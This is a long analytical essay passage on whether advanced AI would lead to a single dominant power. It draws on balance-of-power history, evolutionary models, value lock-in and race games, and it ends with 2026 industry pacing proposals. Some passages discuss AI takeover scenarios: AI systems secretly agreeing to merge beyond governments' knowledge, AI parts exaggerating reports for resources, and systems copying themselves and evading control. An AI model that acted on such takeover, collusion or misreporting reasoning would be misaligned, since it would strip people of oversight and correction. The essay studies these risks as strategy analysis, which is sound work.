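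### How often balancing works

Many scholars of international relations would instead explain Europe's divisions with balance-of-power theory. In this theory, when one state threatens to dominate the others, they form alliances against it, build up their own forces and copy its methods. If this always worked, it would be the lasting force that, according to Premise 4, doesn't exist. It has sometimes worked in Europe, as when alliances defeated Louis XIV and Napoleon.

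Balance of power theory was designed to explain modern Europe, so European evidence is a poor test of whether it holds elsewhere. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) therefore examines other times and places. The same project produced eight case studies for the book *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007). Together they cover seven groups of states between 900 BC and AD 1900.

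| States | Dominant power | What its rivals did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Middle East, 900–600 BC | Assyria | Mostly resisted separately, until Babylonians and Medes joined to destroy it |
| Greece and Persia, fifth century BC | None over both | Some Greek cities united and drove out the Persians, while others sided with Persia |
| Mediterranean, from about 200 BC | Rome | Weaker Greek states asked Rome for help against nearer enemies |
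| India, about 600–232 BC | Magadha, later under the Maurya dynasty | Lost their independence one after another |
| China, to 221 BC | Qin | Formed alliances that Qin broke up |
| The Americas, 1400–1800 | The Aztecs and Incas, each in their own region | Some held out, and some later helped the Spanish |
| East Asia, 1300–1900 | China | Korea and Vietnam mostly accepted a lower rank |

A dominant power emerged in six of the seven cases. Wohlforth and colleagues conclude that lasting hegemonies, in which one state controls the others' foreign policy, have formed routinely, and that balancing does little to explain the periods without one.

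Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons for these failures. Everyone gains when an alliance stops the strongest state, so each member would like the others to do the fighting. A weak state next to the strongest may decide that submission is safer, and a more distant one may join the winning side for a share of the spoils. States can also find it hard to tell which rival is the real danger. The Greek states that called in Rome were worried about the kings of Macedon and Syria, and ended up under Roman control.

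The results count against any theory that says balancing reliably prevents domination. In a review quoted in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, the political scientist Daniel Nexon allows for a weaker theory, in which states without a common government worry about each other's relative power but don't always manage to act on that concern.

These hegemonies were still far from singletons. Kaufman and colleagues count a group of states as hierarchical if one state dominates most of it, and they note that even Rome had powerful neighbours, such as the Parthian Empire. New powers also kept arriving from outside, as Russia and the United States did in Europe, where both helped defeat Germany. A global system has no outside powers that could step in to stop one state from dominating. This favours Premise 4, although new companies could play a similar role in AI if they could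 still obtain chips and keep up with the leaders' methods.

### Whether a coalition could contain a leading AI

Millidge expects weaker AIs to combine against any AI that pulls too far ahead. His main example is multiplayer strategy games such as *Civilization*, where conquest brings more land, and more land makes the next conquest easier. Computer-controlled players rarely prevent this, but human players anticipate it and ally against the leader, who could beat any one of them but not several at once. Millidge says the players usually end up in two large alliances of nearly equal strength.

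He recognises that balancing is easier in games than it was in history, because players can talk instantly and mostly care about winning, whereas kings waited weeks for letters and had other concerns. He thinks internal problems were the main thing that stopped empires until about the seventeenth century, when coalitions became more important. AI systems might communicate as easily as players do, so they could be better at balancing than the states that Wohlforth and colleagues studied. But AI developers can't count on the games' rules, under which players can usually see roughly how strong the leader is and nobody becomes ten times stronger between turns.

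The speed at which a leader pulls ahead matters because its rivals need time to form a coalition. European powers fought France in a series of alliances for more than twenty years before they defeated Napoleon in 1815. Suppose a leader is 1.5 times as strong as each of four rivals, and that disagreements would reduce the strength of an alliance of all four by a quarter. The alliance would then be as strong as three rivals, or twice as strong as the leader. If everyone improves at the same percentage rate, the alliance would keep that advantage however long it took to form. If the leader's relative advantage doubles every two years, the rivals have two years before the leader is as strong as their alliance would be, and if it doubles every month, they have one month.

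They also knew roughly how large his armies were. But a company can use a much better model internally before releasing it, and can improve its software without building anything visible. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not how good the models inside it are. Rivals might therefore realise they needed an alliance only after the leader had become strong enough to beat it, or they might unite against the wrong company.

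Even rivals who recognise the danger in time have to trust one another. Suppose the leader and its four rivals share 100 units of resources equally, and the four can contain the leader only if all of them take part. The leader could offer one rival a total of 30 units to stand aside. That rival would gain 10 by accepting, as long as it expected the leader to keep its promise once nobody could force it to. Qin made deals like this with other Chinese states. Qi stayed out of the fighting while Qin conquered the rest, and then Qin annexed it too, in 221 BC.

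AI systems might make promises that others can verify, for example by building a joint successor, as Dai proposes. Such promises would help members of a coalition trust each other, but they would also help the leader bribe those members, because Qi's main reason to refuse would disappear. It is therefore unclear whether they would favour the coalition or the leader.

A coalition might also secure its members' loyalty by merging them into one system. Fear of a common enemy would then produce the fusion that the argument predicts, but it would leave two large powers. With no third power to fear, those two would not have the same reason to merge with each other.

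For now, any such coalition would consist of companies or governments. Companies that worked together against a market leader could break competition law, so governments would probably have to organise it. Governments have more experience of alliances than companies do, but they may be slower to notice a technical lead and may care more about keeping their own country's company in front.

### Better administration

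Coalitions were often unnecessary in the past because empires had trouble governing what they had conquered. Carneiro describes this problem in Coosa, a large chiefdom in what is now Georgia. Its ruler had left conquered chiefs in office, and when Spaniards visited in 1560, one of those chiefs had stopped paying tribute. Coosa's ruler asked the visitors to help force him to obey. Half a century later in Virginia, the chief Powhatan controlled 163 villages more securely because he had replaced local chiefs with his brothers, half-brothers and sons.

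Larger states found other solutions. Persia used relay stations to carry messages quickly, and China divided each province's government among three officials who watched one another. Taagepera thinks advances like these caused the sudden jump in the size of states around 600 BC. Before then, the effective number of states by area never fell below 8,000, and afterwards it never rose above 1,300. Another jump seems to have begun between 1600 and 1800, and the telegraph later made it possible to hold distant territories together.

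AI could ease administration much further if a ruler staffed every province with copies of one loyal system, as Shulman imagined for emulations. The copies would have no sons to promote or local estates to protect. If the difficulty of administration kept Rome or Persia from growing larger, AI might remove most of that limit. This is probably the best reason from political history to expect another jump in the size of states.

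However, better administration helps every power that has it. The improvements of the past few centuries left the world with several very large states, and six of the fifteen largest in history existed in 1995: Russia, Canada, China, the United States, Brazil and Australia. Whether one power can overcome the others depends largely on how quickly an advance spreads. Light cavalry took about 400 years to spread from the Middle East to China, where Qin used it to defeat its rivals. AI methods have recently spread between companies in months, but a leader whose systems improved quickly enough might need no longer than that to overcome its rivals.

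## Whether a single global agent could hold together without rivals

Suppose one AI system overcame its rivals, or merged with the last of them, and then controlled the world. In the theory of major transitions, competition between groups favours groups whose members cooperate. A sole survivor would have no other group to compete with, so something else would have to keep its parts working together.

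### What remains when there is only one group

In the early 1970s, the population geneticist George Price found an equation that separates the effects of competition between groups from changes inside them. Take several groups of equal size. If p_k is the share of cooperators in group k, and W_k is the average number of offspring its members have, the share of cooperators in the whole population changes by

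Δp = Cov(W_k, p_k)/W + E(W_k Δp_k)/W

where W is the average number of offspring across all the groups. The first term is the between-group part. Its covariance, Cov, is positive when groups with more cooperators have more offspring. The second term averages (E) the changes inside each group, with more weight on groups that have more offspring.

For example, suppose a share p of a group's members cooperate, each non-cooperator has 1 + 5p offspring, and each cooperator has one fewer.

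| Group | Cooperators at first | Offspring of each cooperator and non-cooperator | Cooperators among the offspring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 of 100 | 4 and 5 | 320 of 420, or 76 per cent |
| B | 20 of 100 | 1 and 2 | 20 of 180, or 11 per cent |
| Both | 100 of 200 | | 340 of 600, or 57 per cent |

The share of cooperators falls within both groups but rises overall from 50 to 57 per cent, because group A has many more offspring. The between-group term is +0.12 and the within-group term is about −0.05.

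If group A is the only group, the covariance is zero, however productive the group is, because there is no other group for it to differ from. Only the within-group term is left, and under the same rule, cooperators fall below half of the group after six generations and below 1 per cent after twelve.

Outcompeting its rivals has much the same effect on a group as never having had any. If A and B keep growing without mixing, the overall share of cooperators peaks at about 64 per cent in the third generation and then falls. By then 96 per cent of the population is in group A, so the competition between groups that favoured cooperators is almost over.

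This decline isn't inevitable. In *A Pricean Formalization of Gaia*, Bourrat (2023) expresses selection within a group as the product of three factors: heritability, fitness differences and variation. He puts changes in the members themselves, such as copying errors, in a separate term. If any of the three factors is zero, selection within the group stops. A singleton could avoid the fate of group A if all its parts were alike, or if no part could multiply by acting selfishly.

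### Ant colonies that outgrow their families

Some ants have come fairly close to living without rivals. A typical ant colony is a family, but young Argentine ant queens stay in the colony where they were born. The colony spreads when queens and workers walk to new nests and remain in contact with the old ones. According to Moffett (2019), it can keep expanding until it runs out of suitable sites or other colonies block it. Colonies in the species' native range, around northern Argentina, span only hundreds of metres. In southern Europe, where the species is invasive, one supercolony extends about 6,000 kilometres from Italy to the Atlantic coast of Spain. Its workers never fight each other, though they fight fiercely against a second supercolony.

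With so many queens, the workers raise young that are hardly more related to them than any other ant in the population. Hamilton's rule, rb > c, can't hold when relatedness (r) is zero. In *Unicolonial ants*, Helanterä and colleagues (2009) think these colonies began as ordinary families whose members kept helping each other as the colony grew. Once relatedness has fallen to nearly zero, worker behaviour should slowly degrade. The paper therefore calls these ants "an evolutionary dead end", despite their success at displacing other species.

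Their evidence is that unicolonial species, as biologists call them, are on scattered twigs of the ant family tree instead of filling whole branches. We would expect this pattern if the trait evolves repeatedly and its lineages soon die out, but also if it evolved only recently in each lineage.

Supercolonies could also escape the decline if ants that don't travel far still mostly help relatives, or if workers favour their own kin. *Do unicolonial wood ants favor kin?* (Helanterä, 2009) discusses a supercolony containing several extended families that lived together peacefully even though they seemed to recognise each other as non-kin. *Supercolonies of ants* (Helanterä, 2022) still calls the evolutionary maintenance of supercolonies "enigmatic". The review adds that they have no clear organisation above the level of neighbouring nests, so a supercolony is much less like a body than an ordinary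 colony is.

A singleton made of identical copies would have a relatedness of 1, the opposite extreme from these ants. The ants are a better warning for a singleton formed by merging many different systems that could still multiply separately. Even then, an evolutionary dead end can take many generations to reach, and a supercolony can dominate its surroundings in the meantime.

### The argument over Gaia

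Since the early 1980s, biologists have been arguing about the Gaia hypothesis, which concerns a population of one. Developed by the chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis, it holds that life and its surroundings form a system that keeps the Earth habitable. Bourrat notes that the Sun's output has risen by at least 30 per cent since life began, yet the Earth has stayed at temperatures life can tolerate.

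Critics replied that natural selection can't have shaped the Earth, because the Earth has no competitors or offspring. In 1982, Richard Dawkins considered whether selection among the Earth's parts could have shaped it instead. He doubted this, because organisms that took the benefits without contributing would spread and ruin the arrangement for everyone. The molecular biologist W. Ford Doolittle had made a similar criticism in 1981, and recalls finding Lovelock's book charming but "deeply wrongheaded" about natural selection.

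He later changed his mind. *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* (Arthur and Wilkinson, 2026) describes his newer view, which relies on selection by survival. Imagine 1,000 planets with life, of which 100 have a feature that keeps their climate steady. In each period, a tenth of the steady planets and half of the others lose all their life. After five periods, about 59 steady planets and 28 others still have life, so the steady ones have gone from a tenth of the total to about two thirds without any planet reproducing. Planets that keep their life longer also have more time to acquire further stabilising features.

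Doolittle's reply shows that sorting can happen without reproduction, but it gives little reason to expect any particular singleton to last. In the example, survival changes the mix of planets without making any one of them safer. Someone who found a million-year-old singleton could infer that it was good at lasting, but not how many others had failed.

Arthur and Wilkinson think another process, called sequential selection, may apply more directly to a single system. A system that upsets its own environment breaks down and reorganises, perhaps many times, until it reaches a state that lasts. World governments could similarly collapse and re-form. But this process requires somebody to survive each collapse, and it favours whatever is stable, which might be a group of rivals that keep each other in check.

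Selection among the parts doesn't always harm the whole. In Daisyworld, a simple model of a planet by Andrew Watson and Lovelock, black daisies absorb sunlight and warm their surroundings, while white ones reflect it and cool them. White daisies do better when it is too hot and black ones when it is too cold, so competition between them keeps the temperature steady. In another version, black daisies also produce white clouds that cool the planet, which favours the black daisies, and the white ones die out. Similarly, whether competition inside a singleton would stabilise it would depend on what benefited its parts.

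Bourrat also answers Dawkins's point about free riders. To ruin the whole Earth, a free rider would have to invade every kind of habitat before it destroyed the ones it already lived off. Otherwise, the damage stays local and healthy neighbours move into the empty space. The exception is harm that spreads everywhere, such as a change to the atmosphere. A singleton that ran the same software worldwide would be badly exposed to such harm, because a flaw in one copy would be in all of them.

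### A failing singleton has nobody to correct it

Bostrom argues that other states can act as a check when one state adopts a ruinous economic system. They may overtake or invade it, and some of its people may leave. Technology developed elsewhere may reach it, and its people can look to more successful countries as models for reform. A bad singleton would have none of these correctives. Bostrom also thinks a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and mind control let it stop every internal challenge. If a singleton were both bad and stable, its mistakes could last as long as it did.

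In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson worries about decay and compares things that tend to decline with age to things that keep renewing themselves. Software is one of his examples of decline. Each new feature makes parts of a program depend on one another in unplanned ways, so the next change takes more work, until it is easier to start again from scratch. Legal codes also grow more tangled, though rulers occasionally simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Older firms grow more slowly than young ones, and empires rise and fall. By contrast, the biosphere as a whole and industries with many diverse firms seem to keep innovating, even while their individual members decline.

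Hanson's examples suggest that renewal comes from replacing old units with new ones, which a singleton can't do to itself. But he leaves open whether a world government would rot and asks whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent it. His evidence is also mixed, since he cites research in which firms are no more likely to die as they age and a later study in which premodern states became more fragile with age.

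In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson says he had missed the most worrying case, a world government that competently pursues bad values. *Dangers of Competent Governance* explains that weak government may have driven much of past cultural evolution, because it left room for competition. Better government could make places with good goals thrive and places with bad goals decline faster, which would help in the long run because people could see the difference. This requires several places. Under a singleton with one set of goals, the covariance in Price's equation would be zero for cultures as well.

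A singleton could become stupid and wasteful and still stay in one piece, because there would be no outsider to take advantage. It would break up only if it became too weak to stop its own parts from challenging it.

### Tivy's case against lasting unity

Wolf Tivy, writing in the magazine Palladium in 2023, argues that a single global agent would break up. In his view, minds and states are only roughly unified, and only while they are working against outside resistance. An agent that had conquered the world would have no outside enemy, so he expects its factions would start competing for power.

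He gives several reasons why factions would form. One is that a large agent needs separate parts for separate jobs, and these acquire interests of their own. Armies, spy agencies and big cities compete for resources even when they agree about ultimate aims. Another is that some disagreements can't be settled by thinking. A superintelligence might not know whether to build its economy on something like heavy industry or on self-replicating nanotechnology. If it had to build both to compare them, each would have its own territory and plans, and they would get in each other's way.

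Tivy also expects an agent's values to stop making sense as the agent changes the world. His example is liberty in America, which he thinks was a clear idea in the eighteenth century but has since become ambiguous, partly because of its success. Finally, he points to results in logic, such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what a formal system can prove about itself. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years looking for designs whose goals would provably stay stable, and according to Tivy they gave up.

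The point about factions is strong for any agent whose parts have something to gain for themselves, but weaker for copies that want nothing for themselves. Tivy's claim about outside resistance fits people better than ant colonies, which stay united in peacetime, or animals' bodies, which don't fall apart on islands with no predators. The results in logic also establish less than he suggests. No program can work out whether every possible program will eventually stop, but engineers can still write particular programs that they know will stop. An agent could likewise be very reliable without being able to prove everything about itself. Tivy also doesn't say how long the break-up would take.

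### What keeps a body together

Meynell and Lopez point out in *Gaia* that being an organism is different from being a member of an evolving population. An animal's cells cooperate all its life, but competition with other animals isn't what keeps them cooperating from day to day. The body relies on mechanisms it already has. It grows from a single cell, so its cells start out nearly identical. Damaged cells often kill themselves, and the immune system destroys some of those that don't.

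So a singleton wouldn't need existing rivals to hold together if it had similar mechanisms for policing its parts. Without rivals, the between-group term in Price's equation is zero, but the rate at which cooperation declines depends on the within-group term, and good enough policing can make that decline very slow.

This comparison has two difficulties. First, competition among enormous numbers of bodies shaped these mechanisms over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a singleton's designers couldn't practise on a population of singletons. They could test parts of the design on companies or fleets of copies, but some problems might appear only at full size. Second, bodies age and get cancer despite their defences. Animal lineages last because each generation starts again from a single cell. A singleton has no offspring, but it could imitate this by regularly restarting its parts from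 saved copies.

### Storing goals without errors

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could make some institutions last for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. They are particularly interested in value lock-in, in which powerful agents come to hold a much narrower range of values than they might have and become very unlikely to adopt others. They claim this will be feasible but don't estimate how likely it is.

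They first argue that computers can store goals almost perfectly. Suppose a singleton keeps its goals in a file of a billion bits, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping every year. If it keeps several copies and once a year resets every bit to the value that most copies have, the error rate falls very quickly as it adds copies.

| Copies | Chance that a given bit is wrong after a year | Errors in the whole file |
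| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in a million | About 1,000 a year |
| 3 | 3 in a trillion | One every 330 years or so |
| 5 | 1 in 10¹⁷ | One every 100 million years |
| 7 | 3.5 in 10²³ | One every 29 trillion years |

With three copies, for instance, two have to fail on the same bit in the same year, which has a probability of about 3 × (10⁻⁶)². Better codes need less storage, and similar methods protect calculations too. These figures assume that errors are independent. They wouldn't be if a meteor hit a computer holding all the copies, so Finnveden and colleagues would spread the copies around the world. A saboteur who could reach most of the copies would be a bigger problem.

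The blog post *Increasingly bizarre typos?* mentions a second limitation. Error correction can nearly eliminate mistakes once the basic error rate is below a certain threshold, but only if somebody can say what counts as an error. It is easy to identify a flipped bit as an error, but much harder to judge whether a change of mind is one.

### Goals that change through learning

A singleton could store its goals perfectly and still come to act on them differently. Suppose its goal is to protect democracy, and people later learn to copy their minds. If every copy gets a vote, the richest people can buy elections by copying themselves, and if copies don't get votes, most of the population may have no say. The people who wrote the goal never decided how it should apply to copied minds.

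Finnveden and colleagues admit that learning could also change an AI's values directly if those values are spread throughout its thinking, as human values seem to be. They suggest using fresh copies of the original AI for difficult or important decisions. The copies could hear the evidence in different orders, discuss it and vote. AIs that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more. The institution could also reset its working systems frequently, much as Shulman's emulation owners would delete copies before they drifted.

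Voting removes random differences between copies but not a bias they share. If new information gives each copy a 40 per cent chance of abandoning the original goal, a majority of 101 copies will keep that goal about 98 per cent of the time. If the chance is 60 per cent, a majority will abandon it about 98 per cent of the time. Finnveden and colleagues say that a sufficiently cautious institution could avoid such information by banning some kinds of philosophy or even halting technological progress. That might keep the institution stable, but it would cause the stagnation that worries Bostrom and Hanson.

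The paper is less certain about preventing drift than about storing information. It gives more weight to stability for millions of years on Earth, which complete stagnation would allow, than to stability for trillions of years, which would require space travel and perhaps dealing with aliens. It also assumes that people have learned to give AI systems the goals they intend. Its explanation of why past states were unstable partly agrees with Bostrom. One cause is foreign intervention, which ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, and a world government would remove it. The absence of rivals would therefore make a singleton more durable but leave its mistakes uncorrected.

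### Parts that disagree

Even parts with the same written goals can come into conflict if they have separate budgets or territories. Suppose a singleton gives more resources to divisions that report good results, and divisions that exaggerate grow 5 per cent faster each year than honest ones. If exaggerators start with 1 per cent of all resources, they will control half after about 94 years. This can happen without an error in any stored file, because the budget rule gives exaggerators higher fitness and selection within the singleton then favours them.

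Finnveden and colleagues propose that one central system should interpret the goals, with every other part trying to do what that system wants. A division that was unsure would then ask the central system instead of following its own reading. This should work better on Earth than between distant stars, where questions take years to arrive. A single interpreter is also a single point of failure, so they suggest several interpreters that settle their differences before anyone acts. To protect against rebels, they rely on the institution having a far larger number of loyal AI systems than anyone else, enough to watch every person individually if necessary. Of the remaining weaknesses, they are least sure about cybersecurity, since centralised power might be vulnerable to worldwide attacks that couldn't bring down a divided world.

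A singleton that started as one AI system and its copies would hold together more easily than one formed by merging rivals, because copies begin with almost no variation. Former rivals might bring different goals, habits and secret backups, so a merged singleton would probably have the most internal conflict just after it formed, when its methods of control were newest.

### Competition on purpose

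Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies inside it, so they could learn from each other's mistakes. This would restore the between-group term one level down. If these societies competed and the singleton copied the methods of the most successful ones, cooperative societies could spread, as group A did at first. To prevent one society from winning and ending the competition, the singleton would have to keep setting up new societies that differed from each other.

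This could prevent much of the decay that Hanson describes, but the singleton would have to choose what counted as success. If its goals were bad, competition would make its regions better at serving them. Regions would also gain by deceiving or influencing whoever judged the contest, and a region that won repeatedly might become strong enough to challenge the centre. If the centre kept every region too weak to do that, no region could replace the centre when it was failing.

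## What the argument would mean for AI strategy

Life under a singleton that let different societies compete would be very different from life under one that suppressed them. Anyone deciding what to do about AI therefore needs to know how likely a singleton is to form, whether anything could prevent it, and whether it would be good.

### Likely, unavoidable and desirable

People often run these claims together. Suppose the chance of a singleton is p, the value of a future with one is S, and the value of a multipolar future is M. The expected value of the future is then

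pS + (1 − p)M

A singleton is likely if p is well above a half, unavoidable if p is 1 no matter what anyone does, and desirable if S is greater than M. The table shows what three policies would add if S is 40 and M is 60.

| Policy | Gain if a singleton is likely (p = 0.8) | Gain if it is unavoidable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make a singleton 10 points better | 8 | 10 |
| Make a multipolar world 10 points better | 2 | 0 |
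| Make a singleton 10 percentage points less likely | 2 | Impossible |

Someone who thinks a singleton is 80 per cent likely should mostly try to improve it, but can still gain something by preparing for a multipolar world or making one more likely. Someone who thinks a singleton is unavoidable can only try to improve it. Neither has a reason to hurry. If ten more years of research would raise the chance that a singleton has good goals from 20 to 60 per cent, even someone certain that one is coming should want those ten years.

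Whether S is greater than M depends a lot on who would be in charge. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* responds to readers who thought that even a global dictator might well work out what is truly valuable and bring it about. It argues that people agree about health and wealth today partly because these help with almost any goal. With better technology, one person might choose a life of constant pleasure and another a life that satisfies their other preferences, and the two lives would look less and less alike. A ruler might also pick AI advisers who share his assumptions, as politicians do with human advisers. This is a good reason to oppose a singleton under one person's control, but a weaker reason to oppose one that many groups designed together.

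### Five responses

Someone who expects a singleton could try to build it first, settle its values in advance, negotiate the terms of a merger, delay the merger, or preserve several separate powers for as long as that is useful.

The case for building superintelligence first relies on what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. On this view, whoever first builds superintelligence will gain overwhelming power, because AI that does AI research will keep widening any lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard to gain a lead large enough that it could use some of that time for safety work. Once it was clearly going to win, it could offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits on AI.

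Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that the United States might lose, that China might go to war before it lost, and that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home. Amadori and colleagues also note that the dominance doctrine assumes the builders can control what they build, and that neither country wins if they can't.

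Settling the values beforehand would help whoever builds the singleton. No country benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods for giving AI the intended goals. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Choosing the goals is harder. A mistake could become permanent, so it may be better to agree on a procedure for changing the goals later.

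The terms of a merger depend heavily on when the parties negotiate. Suppose again that two rivals want the same 100 units of resources and each values them at the square root of the amount, but that competing destroys nothing. If their chances of winning are even, each would accept as little as 25 units rather than compete. If one side's chance rises to 90 per cent, it will want at least 81 units and the other will accept as little as 1. Aschenbrenner's plan is to make the offer late, which suits a leader who is sure of staying ahead, but everyone else should want to bargain early.

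Delay helps only if somebody uses the time well, and it may not last. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so limits on chips would no longer delay it.

Keeping several independent powers preserves the outside correction that a singleton lacks. This arrangement could be temporary, lasting only until people understood enough to design a good singleton. But the powers might then refuse to merge, and the more of them there are, the harder it is to get them all to agree to a delay.

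### How a forecast can start a race

In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race might itself make conflict more likely and encourage developers to neglect safety. A simple game shows how this could happen.

Developers A and B are competing for a prize worth 100. Each can be careful or race. Both believe there is a probability b that the winner will take everything, and that otherwise they will share the prize equally. If only one of them races, it has an 80 per cent chance of coming first, but there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If both race or both are careful, they have equal chances of coming first, and if both race, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. A's expected payoffs are:

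| | B is careful | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is careful | 50 | 45 − 27b |
| A races | 45 + 27b | 40 |

A gains by racing, whatever B does, if 27b is greater than 5, that is, if b is above about 19 per cent. If both are certain that the winner takes everything, A expects 72 instead of 50 by racing against a careful rival, and 40 instead of 18 against one who also races. So both race and each expects 40, although each would have expected 50 if both had been careful.

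A forecast of a singleton can fulfil itself only if racing also makes a singleton more likely. This might happen if racers kept their methods secret, or if governments put all their resources behind one company. Suppose the chance that the winner takes everything is 10 per cent when both developers are careful and 40 per cent when both race. If experts publish a forecast of 10 per cent, both stay careful, and if they publish 40 per cent, both race, so either forecast turns out to be accurate.

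The forecast would not be self-fulfilling if racing made a singleton less likely, for example by attracting new competitors or keeping existing ones evenly matched. It also wouldn't be self-fulfilling if one system was going to dominate whatever anyone did, because the forecast would then be right without having caused the outcome.

Fear of disaster can also prevent a race, but only if each developer expects the other to be careful. If the chance of disaster is 40 per cent when one races and 60 per cent when both do, then even with b at 1, when B is careful A gets 50 by being careful too and 48 by racing. But if B races, A gets 20 by racing too and only 12 by being careful.

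An agreement with penalties would need less trust. With the original risks and b at 1, racing gains A 22 whatever B does. If inspectors caught 60 per cent of racers and each one caught lost 40, the expected penalty would be 24, which exceeds that gain and so is enough to deter racing. It might be safer for inspectors to report whether a company is following the rules than to report how good its models are, because in a model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams took more risks when they knew more about each other's capabilities.

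Finally, the other side may not believe the forecast. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and say that it is mainly Americans who have promoted the idea of a race. In the game, a developer with b at 0 stays careful even against a racer, because it expects a payoff of 45 from staying careful and 40 from racing. The danger is that it takes its rival's racing as evidence that the winner will take everything.

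### The case for central control

The strongest argument for central control is that unpoliced competition favours systems that don't look after people. A system that uses a little of its resources to do so will grow slightly more slowly than one that doesn't, so its share of all resources will shrink towards nothing, like that of the depositor with the lower interest rate in Hardin's example. A rule that every system must support some number of people wouldn't solve the problem, since each would use as few resources on them as the rule allowed. Companies could produce the same result without any system seizing power, if each kept handing over slightly more decisions to AI than its competitors had and outsiders couldn't easily tell how many any of them had handed over.

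This argument requires an enforcer strong enough to punish cheaters. The enforcer could be a single AI system or an alliance of many systems that share some basic values and unite against any member that abandons them. Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers both, although the alliance might leave its members free to do almost anything else. So the argument supports common enforcement of a few rules much more than it supports putting one system in charge of everything.

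Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want central control of one activity, the copying of AI systems. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that they don't think the danger depends on superior intelligence, since even the rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects. They say humans must control copying completely, because partial control favours systems that evade it. But control can't be complete if one country opts out, and developers have already released many models that anyone can download and copy. Governments might have to settle for preventing the most capable systems from copying themselves.

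Others would centralise development itself. Rendall and colleagues describe proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI research, modelled on the failed American plans of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought consider a more modest version, a single Western project. It would end racing between Western companies but might provoke China to race harder, and they find it unclear whether it would be more secure. They tentatively oppose it because it would concentrate so much power.

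### The case for several powers

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues from history for a plural world, in which billions of people have access to many AI systems. He says that plural societies have done the most for people's freedom and well-being, and that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. Because he thinks fears of runaway AI rest largely on thought experiments, he puts the burden of proof on those who want a singleton.

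A reader of Naam's essay objected that nobody would want a wonderful diversity of nuclear and biological weapons. The strength of this objection depends on how many powers there are. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe in a given year, five of them add up to about 0.5 per cent a year, but ten thousand make a catastrophe almost certain every year. Five independent powers would already prevent most of the concentration that worries Naam. Giving everyone the most dangerous systems would therefore add a lot of risk and little further protection from tyranny, unless better defences limited the harm any one user could do.

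Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, has proposed AI systems that each look after one community and have no ambitions beyond it. Communities would deal with their own problems and pass upwards only those they couldn't settle. Because each system would answer to people who knew the local situation, nobody would have to work out what was best for all of humanity. However, a company could probably make more money from a system without such limits, and its owners could use that money to expand. Tang's supporters can cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which committed countries to cutting ozone-depleting chemicals before good replacements were available for every use. But those chemicals were worth far less to their makers than advanced AI might be, so local systems would need good defences or powerful allies.

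As a technical defence, *Multipolar AI is Underrated* recommends the principle of least authority, which gives each part of a computer system only the permissions it needs for its job. The operating system core seL4 works this way, so an attacker who takes over one component doesn't automatically gain control of the rest. Its designers proved mathematically that it keeps components apart, and vehicles that used it withstood attacks in a test by the American defence research agency DARPA.

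Many separate AI systems can still act together like a single system. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues suggest that general intelligence may first appear in a network of specialised agents, none of which has it alone. Testing each agent separately would miss dangers that arise only when they work together. The paper proposes that such agents trade in controlled markets with auditable records, reputations that agents can lose and limits on contact with the outside economy. This would make a world of many AI systems safer, but whoever runs the market would have a great deal of power.

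### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that countries keep the world multipolar by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid to dominate it through AI. They would start with spies and cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Governments that expect such attacks would have little to gain from a bid for dominance.

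In the race game, sabotage lowers the chance that the winner takes everything. If that chance would otherwise be 100 per cent, and a successful attack leaves the two sides sharing equally, attacks have to succeed at least 81 or 82 per cent of the time to remove the incentive to race. That rate would be hard to reach. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and it is hard to imagine either the United States or China bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres over apparently harmless research. But they think a government might risk nuclear war to avoid being permanently dominated, just as the United States risked it over missiles in Cuba. If so, deterrence might be strongest when a mistake would do the most harm.

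Governments would also have to distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial research, and AI is much harder to count than missiles. Even then, deterrence works only against conquest. If two countries' AI systems secretly agreed to merge, as they do in *AI 2027*, neither government would know there was anything to sabotage.

### The pacing proposals of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within hours. The race game would predict that they all wanted to slow down but hadn't done so separately. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the main obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition.

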